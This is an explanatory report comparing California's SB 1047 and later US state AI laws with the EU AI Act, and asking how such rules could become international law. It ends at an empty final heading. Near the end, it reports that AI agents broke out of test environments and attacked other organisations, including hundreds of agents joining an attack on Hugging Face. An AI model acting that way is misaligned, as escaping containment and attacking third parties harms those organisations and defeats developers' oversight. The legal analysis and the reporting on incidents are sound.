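# How California's SB 1047 and EU AI rules could become international law

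## What does it mean for a domestic AI rule to become international law?

International law is the body of rules that bind countries in their dealings with one another. Countries make most of it themselves, either by agreeing to treaties or by consistently acting in a way that they come to regard as a legal duty or right. The content of a new rule sometimes comes from a law or claim that one country first made for itself. Domestic laws on artificial intelligence (AI) already exist. The question is whether a rule written in California or the European Union (EU) could end up binding countries that had no part in writing it.

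California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have placed safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU AI Act, which regulates companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, is law and applies in stages. The first binding treaty on AI is the 2024 Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. As of autumn 2026, the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reported that only the EU had deposited one by September 2026.

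### The sources of international law, and whom they bind

Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries. It lists three primary sources of international law: treaties ("conventions" in the Statute), custom, and general principles of law. Judicial decisions and scholars' writings are only "subsidiary means" of working out what the rules are. The list dates from 1920, when it was written for an earlier court, the Permanent Court of International Justice (International Court of Justice, 2019). A candidate rule may count as international law if one or more of the recognised sources attests it (Crawford, *Sources of International Law*), so being popular, sensible or widely used is not enough.

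A treaty binds only its parties. Signing a treaty does not usually make a country a party; the country must also ratify it, which often means a vote in its parliament. Signing still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on how treaties work, a country that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat that treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio makes this point about the countries that have signed the Framework Convention but not ratified it.

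Custom reaches much further, since it binds all countries, including those that never voted on the rule or put anything in writing. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, allows two exceptions. A country that openly objects while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it; lawyers call such a country a persistent objector. Some customs also apply only among a limited group of countries, such as those in one region.

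General principles also apply to countries without their separate consent to each one. They come in part from ideas common to the world's national legal systems, and the familiar ones are broad, such as the duty to act in good faith and the rule that a court does not retry a case it has finally decided. Judges use them mostly to fill gaps. A detailed duty on AI developers, such as reporting to a regulator within a set number of days, seems unlikely to enter international law this way, though a very general duty of care might.

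Lawyers also refer to soft law, meaning declarations, codes and resolutions that state norms without binding anyone. Much of what governments have jointly said about AI is soft law. Under Conclusion 12 of the International Law Commission's 2018 draft conclusions on customary law, a resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may provide evidence of one or contribute to its development. The conclusions are themselves soft law. According to the Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, an official history of the project, the UN General Assembly "took note" of them in December 2018 and brought them to the attention of countries, but did not enact them. They carry weight because the Commission surveyed a great deal of practice and took comments from governments.

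### Custom: what countries do, and why they do it

Customary international law has two elements, state practice and opinio juris. State practice is what countries do and say, including diplomatic notes, statutes, court decisions, votes, and deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Opinio juris is countries' acceptance that the practice is a legal right or duty.

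Regular practice creates a legal duty only if countries also believe the law requires it. Governments regularly roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but the United Nations commentary gives this as an example of a practice that could never generate a legal duty, because nobody thinks it is legally required. A host who omits the carpet is rude but breaks no law. By contrast, countries claim immunity from each other's courts as a right, and those that grant it acknowledge that international law obliges them to. The International Court of Justice relied on this kind of evidence in its *Jurisdictional Immunities* case. A court that ignores the immunity exposes its country to a legal claim.

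Practice alone therefore does not establish opinio juris, and the Commission requires separate evidence for each element. Practice without legal conviction is only usage, and the Commission calls a conviction that states don't put into practice "mere aspiration". The Commission also says that a country does not show opinio juris if it acts only from convenience or political expediency, or only to comply with its own domestic law. Better evidence comes from a government that says explicitly that international law requires what it is doing, or that keeps to a practice despite real disadvantage to itself.

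### The North Sea cases and the three relations between treaty and custom

Treaties and custom often develop together, and the leading account of how they do so comes from the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the continental shelf, the shallow seabed off their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. But the West German coast bends inwards. Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* explains that equidistance lines drawn from the two ends of a recessed coast soon meet, cutting off the country in the middle from the seabed beyond.

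Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf required neighbouring states to use an equidistant boundary unless they agreed on another or special circumstances justified one. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so the convention itself could not bind it. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to argue that the equidistance rule was also customary international law.

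They argued that in the 1950s, before the treaty, the law was still forming and practice was uneven. In their view, the International Law Commission's drafting, the reactions of governments and the conference itself then consolidated the emerging custom, which "crystallized" when the conference adopted the text. Crystallisation means that an unfinished practice hardens into a rule around the time a treaty is made.

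The Court did not quarrel with the idea, only with its use here. The Commission had proposed equidistance "with considerable hesitation, somewhat on an experimental basis", which is not how one records an emerging rule of law. The treaty also let any country opt out of Article 6 by entering a reservation. That would be odd if the article stated custom, because custom has equal force for everyone. Articles 1 to 3, on the right of a coastal country to its shelf, permitted no reservations, and the Court inferred that the negotiators had regarded those articles as reflecting or crystallising custom. (The right itself went back to a proclamation that the United States issued in 1945. So the one treaty held a national claim that had become general law next to a useful technical method that had not.)

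Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that the custom had developed since 1958 under the treaty's influence. The Court called this process "perfectly possible" but set demanding conditions for it. The treaty provision must be able to serve as a general rule. The practice of countries, including those whose interests the rule specially affects, must be "extensive and virtually uniform" and show a general recognition of a legal obligation. A short time may be enough if these conditions are met.

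The two governments could point to some fifteen boundaries drawn, or planned, on the equidistance principle. More than half of the countries concerned were, or soon became, parties to the 1958 treaty and were presumably just applying it. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the others believed custom required the method, which they could have chosen for its obvious practical advantages. By eleven votes to six, it held that the equidistance rule did not bind West Germany. It also rejected the West German theory of a "just and equitable share" and sent all three countries back to negotiate on equitable principles.

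Conclusion 11 of the Commission's 2018 text generalises from this. A treaty rule may reflect custom in three ways:

- It codifies a custom that already existed. The Court mentioned a sister treaty of 1958, on the high seas, whose preamble declares that it restates established principles.
- It crystallises a custom that had begun to emerge, as Denmark and the Netherlands said of Article 6.
- It starts a new custom, because countries go on to follow the rule generally and accept it as law.

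In each case the treaty text proves little without practice and opinio juris to support it. The United Nations commentary explains that when the parties to a treaty follow its rule among themselves, they may only be keeping their promise, so their conduct is weak evidence of custom. Stronger evidence comes from countries outside the treaty that follow the rule anyway. Repeating the same clause in many treaties does not prove that it is custom either, since countries may write a duty into a treaty because no general rule yet imposes it.

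### Market pressure, copying and legal obligation

People who say a European or Californian AI rule is "going global" may mean any of several things. To tell them apart, suppose the EU requires developers to keep certain technical documents about their AI models, and a Canadian company wants to sell in the EU.

The company writes the documents, and may find it cheaper to do so for every model it makes, including those it sells only at home, so a European rule shapes products in Toronto. This is one half of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them worldwide or legislatures copy them. But the company owes this duty under EU law, and can end it by leaving the European market. Canada has not promised any other country that it will follow the rule. The company's behaviour is not state practice either. Under the United Nations commentary, the conduct of transnational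 corporations matters only indirectly, through how countries respond to it.

If Canada's parliament likes the rule and enacts its own version, Canadian companies must obey it whether or not they export, and the statute counts as Canadian practice. But parliament could repeal it the next year, and no foreign government would have legal grounds to object. If fifty parliaments did the same, the result would resemble the fifteen seabed boundaries, a visible pattern with several possible explanations. The Commission regards legislation as mostly the product of political choices. A statute can still be valuable evidence of opinio juris, particularly where the legislature says that international law requires the measure. A statute passed because the European model looked sensible, or because local firms already complied with it, does not show opinio juris.

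A domestic AI rule becomes international law for Canada only when Canada owes other countries a duty to follow it, under a treaty it has ratified or a custom that binds it. If Canada then repealed its own version of the rule, it might be in breach. Another country to which it owed the duty could protest and demand that Canada comply, and could go to the International Court of Justice if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

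The rule would also have to change form, because domestic AI laws mostly tell companies what to do, whereas an international rule would normally oblige each country to ensure that companies under its authority do it. The Framework Convention already takes this form. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions.

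Market pressure and copying may well make it easier for a domestic AI rule to become international law. A government gives up little by ratifying a treaty whose terms its companies or statutes already meet, and copied laws supply the state practice that customary international law requires. But neither creates an international obligation, so the number of firms or legislatures that have adopted a rule does not show whether it is international law.

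### Why California and the EU are unusual starting points

The textbook path from domestic rule to international law begins with a country, which can act for itself abroad. California is part of a country and the EU is a union of countries, so both depart from that path.

The US Constitution forbids California and other states to enter into treaties, and the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows only countries to be parties to its cases. California's laws can count towards customary international law, because the acts of a country's territorial units count as that country's conduct, but the practice of central government usually weighs more. A Californian rule can therefore reach a treaty negotiation only if the US federal government or another country takes it up. SB 1047 is even further from becoming international law because it never became law in California, and it can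 have influence only through its ideas.

The EU, an organisation of 27 countries, legislates for its members and can conclude treaties in its own name. This power allowed it to ratify the Framework Convention before any country had. It also took part in negotiating the convention, alongside the Council of Europe's 46 members and 11 other countries. Like California, the EU cannot be a party before the International Court of Justice. Its conduct can still count towards customary international law, most clearly in fields where its members have given it exclusive powers and it acts in their place. The EU can therefore bring its own rules into a treaty negotiation and bind itself and its members, but countries outside it, such as Japan, Brazil and the United States, must consent for themselves.

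## What did California's SB 1047 require, and which later laws took up its ideas?

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent the largest AI models from causing disasters. California's legislature passed it in the last week of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include parts of the bill's final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

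### The models and harms in the bill

SB 1047 determined which AI models to regulate by the number of computing operations used to train them and the cost of that training. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost above $100 million. Developers estimated the cost themselves, using the average market price of rented computing power when training began. From 2027, a California agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation, so models that cost less to train would have remained outside the bill however dangerous they were.

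SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations had already appeared in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models they trained with more computation than that. The order also covered large computing clusters, which it defined by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. SB 1047 used the same two figures to define a computing cluster. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California wrote the 10^26 threshold into law that September.

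Companies often take a finished model and train it further on new data, a step known as fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. With less computation, the altered copy could count as a "derivative", and the original developer still had to take care that it did no critical harm. (The drafting is awkward here. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which seems to leave most small alterations in neither class.)

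SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, under little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

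### What developers had to do

Most of the duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which SB 1047 called a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to California's Attorney General on request.

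A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The strictest rule barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company could follow its own protocol fully and still break the law, because a court would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable.

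From 2026, the bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if nobody had been harmed. They also had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies that operated large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

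The Attorney General could seek a fine if a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also sue for damages and court orders.

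### The debate and the veto

Supporters wanted the government to act before a disaster. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) quoted Wiener's complaint about a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", and reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Wiener also presented the bill as modest, calling it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* (2024).

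Many in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported "staunch resistance", including from OpenAI, and described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued that it would have stifled innovation and threatened California's place as the industry's global hub. Much of this dispute is about the bill's open-ended duty of care. A standard such as "reasonable care" can still apply as the technology changes, but developers cannot know in advance what a court will find reasonable.

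Newsom accepted only part of the industry's case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computation. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

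Newsom had a point about small models, given SB 1047's fixed $100 million floor. But his argument for vetoing the bill is hard to square with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also selects models by computation, adds a test of the developer's revenue, and applies regardless of where the model is used. Its duties differ from SB 1047's much more than its targets do, which suggests that the duties were the larger obstacle.

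### What the later laws kept

After the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts that included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (2024). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, cites the recommendations of the working group that followed. Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

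SB 53 mainly requires developers to be open about what they do. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company in effect writes the rule that California enforces, and it may change that rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to the large ones. The law also creates a new duty for large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models.

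New York's original bill was closer to SB 1047. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models based on a threshold of 10^26 training operations and a $100 million cost, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported. She signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make further rules.

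Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described as largely modelled on the other two laws. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), adds a yearly audit requirement.

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | What became of it |
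|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500m | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Compute threshold kept, cost test replaced |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500m of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of damage, in one incident | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Kept, with a higher damage figure |
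| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
| Safety framework | Before training, to a standard of reasonable care | Developer publishes its own and must follow it | As SB 53 | As SB 53, from 2028 | Weakened |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Dropped, then brought back in Illinois |
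| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Deadline weakened, then brought back |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks | None in the act | As SB 53 | Narrowed; absent in New York |
| Checks on computing customers | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped |
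| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | Weakened |
| Start | Audits and main fines from 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | |

New York and Illinois restored SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline, but they apply it to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which is much narrower than SB 1047's. For example, SB 1047 could have required a report within 72 hours if thieves copied a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Under all three later laws, the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or injury.

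California returned to audits in September 2026 with two more laws, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explained that AB 1405 requires auditors who check AI systems for compliance with California law to register from 1 January 2029, while SB 813 creates a voluntary, government-approved class of "independent verification organizations". SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its author. Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch" for AI, which might revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement in some form.

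Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the laws of California, New York and Illinois "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. That gives developers a strong commercial reason to meet the shared requirements nationwide. Under customary international law, however, all three statutes count as the practice of a single country.

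### Did only the milder bills pass?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that the bills that passed were milder and mirrored what companies were already doing. SB 53 fits this description well. Its findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York's amendments repeat the sentence almost word for word. New York's switch from its own text to California's also fits the think tank's argument.

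Wiener's description of SB 1047 fits the claim less well. If he was right that the bill codified promises the companies had already made, then it failed despite resembling existing practice. Companies can reinterpret or abandon a voluntary promise, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether they had been careful enough. The legislature still passed the bill, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it.

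Illinois is a bigger problem for the claim that only mild rules passed, because its audit requirement goes beyond anything in SB 53. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that the bill passed with broad bipartisan support and that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The Illinois audit is milder than the one in SB 1047. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has published and followed its own framework, whereas SB 1047's auditor would also have examined whether the company took reasonable care. But the Illinois audit is still compulsory and backed by million-dollar fines. If that counts as mild, the claim comes close to defining any rule that passed as mild.

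The claim therefore describes 2024 and 2025 better than 2026, and it is based on very few bills. Still, it identifies requirements that a treaty negotiator could borrow from US state law today. All three statutes require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but none forbids the release of a dangerous model.

### International standards in US state law

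International texts also influence US state laws. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York and Illinois laws include the same requirement. None of the three laws names a particular standard, but the phrase would naturally cover the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are not binding by themselves.

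This is a light duty, because a developer has to explain its approach to standards but does not have to adopt any. If its framework commits it to a particular international standard, however, California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that commitment. A company can therefore make a voluntary international standard enforceable against itself in California.

International standards may also affect which models SB 53 covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards", a phrase SB 1047 also used. The department must consider thresholds in international standards, but it must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. California may also let developers meet its incident-reporting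 duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but SB 53 has no such provision for EU or international rules.

These clauses are not evidence of opinio juris. SB 53's findings justify the law on grounds of transparency, accountability and public safety, and do not mention any duty under international law. California's legislators treated international standards as a source of technical guidance.

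Auditors who register under AB 1405, one of the two auditing laws, must describe operating procedures that refer to applicable standards, including ISO standards. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both auditing bills because national and international standards were still developing, and warned that a separate Californian regime could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

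An Illinois bill of February 2026, SB 3444, relied on foreign rules more directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. As introduced, the bill would consider those publishing conditions met if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

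## What do the EU's AI rules require, and what do they share with California's?

The EU AI Act regulates the large general-purpose models that California's SB 1047 and SB 53 target, as well as AI in recruitment, policing, schools and medical devices. The overlap is in one chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models, and in a code of practice that explains how to comply with that chapter.

### The Act's risk categories

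Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explained. The next tier covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or serve as safety components in lifts and toys. Companies that supply them must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Lighter rules require disclosure that a chatbot is automated and labels on deepfakes. Most other uses are subject to few or no duties.

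The high-risk rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The high-risk rules would be difficult to move into a treaty because they depend heavily on these European standards and authorities. A ban on social scoring would be easier to include because it needs much less institutional support.

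Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company may not market a system intended for either purpose, or a general image tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The test for general tools works much like SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, because an authority judges whether the developer's precautions were good enough. EU legislators accepted this kind of open-ended standard for sexual images, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it for catastrophic harm.

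### General-purpose models and systemic risk

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies often build products on it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* applies the term to models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 operations. Their providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

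Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, security and fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers may contest this presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

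The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This partly answers Newsom's objection that a computation threshold overlooks small but dangerous models. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. It has said the threshold is under review, but the figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

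Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* sets out what providers of these models must do:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack.

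According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fine-tune someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a cut-off for fine-tuning of one third of the computation used to train the original model. SB 1047 had a similar but fixed cut-off of 30 per cent of the bill's computation threshold for a covered model.

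### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves much unspecified, such as how a provider should test a model or how fast "without undue delay" is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills these gaps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

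Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties behind it. Under *Article 55*, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance, with less certainty that the Commission will accept them.

Under the safety chapter, each signatory must write a safety framework, much as developers must under SB 53. The company identifies the risks its model may pose and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with risk levels it set in advance, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it also writes a report on the model for the AI Office.

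The Code falls between SB 1047, which bans releases that a court finds unreasonably risky, and SB 53, which has no such ban. Under the Code, the company first judges the risk using its own criteria, but the AI Office can question both the criteria and the result.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

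The first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Most of the leading American companies had therefore accepted a European safety text, but their own government had not, and a treaty would need governments to agree.

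### Why the Act's foreign reach does not bind foreign countries

Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For AI systems, the finished products built on models, the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU, so that the AI Office has someone there to deal with.

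Despite its wide reach, the Act is not international law, because its duties fall on companies and not on their governments. If OpenAI sells a model in France without testing it properly, the Commission can fine OpenAI, but the United States has not broken any promise to the EU.

Through the Omnibus, the EU likewise delayed its high-risk rules by a year or more without asking any foreign government. If the dates had been set in a treaty, the other parties would have had to agree to the change.

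Foreign governments that stay silent when the EU fines their companies might still be accepting its power to regulate its own market in this way. Accepting that power would not create a duty to pass similar rules themselves. Even this acceptance is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that President Trump had accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

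### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

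The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dated them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

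Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In one case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such cases, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a weakness in any reporting duty, because a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does not cover incidents the developer misses.

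It is also unclear how far the Act covers an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

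By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation of a developer under the rules for general-purpose AI. Bloomberg reported that it planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. It is still unknown whether the EU will punish a large American developer under these rules.

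### The EU rules and the US state laws compared

In the table's EU column, "Code" marks anything that appears only in the voluntary Code of Practice. The other entries come from binding EU law or describe how the Commission applies it.

| Element | EU rules | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumption above 10^25 operations; Commission can designate others | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500m revenue | As SB 53 |
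| Safety framework | Duty to assess and mitigate risk; written framework (Code) | Written before training, to a standard of reasonable care | Developer publishes its own and must follow it | As SB 53 |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days by type of harm (Code) | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit; outside experts test the model, with exceptions (Code) | Yearly audit of compliance | None required | None required |
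| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive applies; AI Office has a reporting tool | Employees, including contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks | None in the act |
| Shutdown | No duty to build in a shutdown; Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |

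Two of these entries need qualification. Virkkunen described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act, but Article 55 requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, and the detailed commitment to use independent evaluators is in the Code. Those evaluators examine what the model can do, whereas SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether the company had obeyed the law. The Commission's power to recall a model is also weaker than a shutdown duty in one respect, because the Commission can take a model off the European market but cannot switch off a copy that the developer is running for itself in California.

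### The shared core

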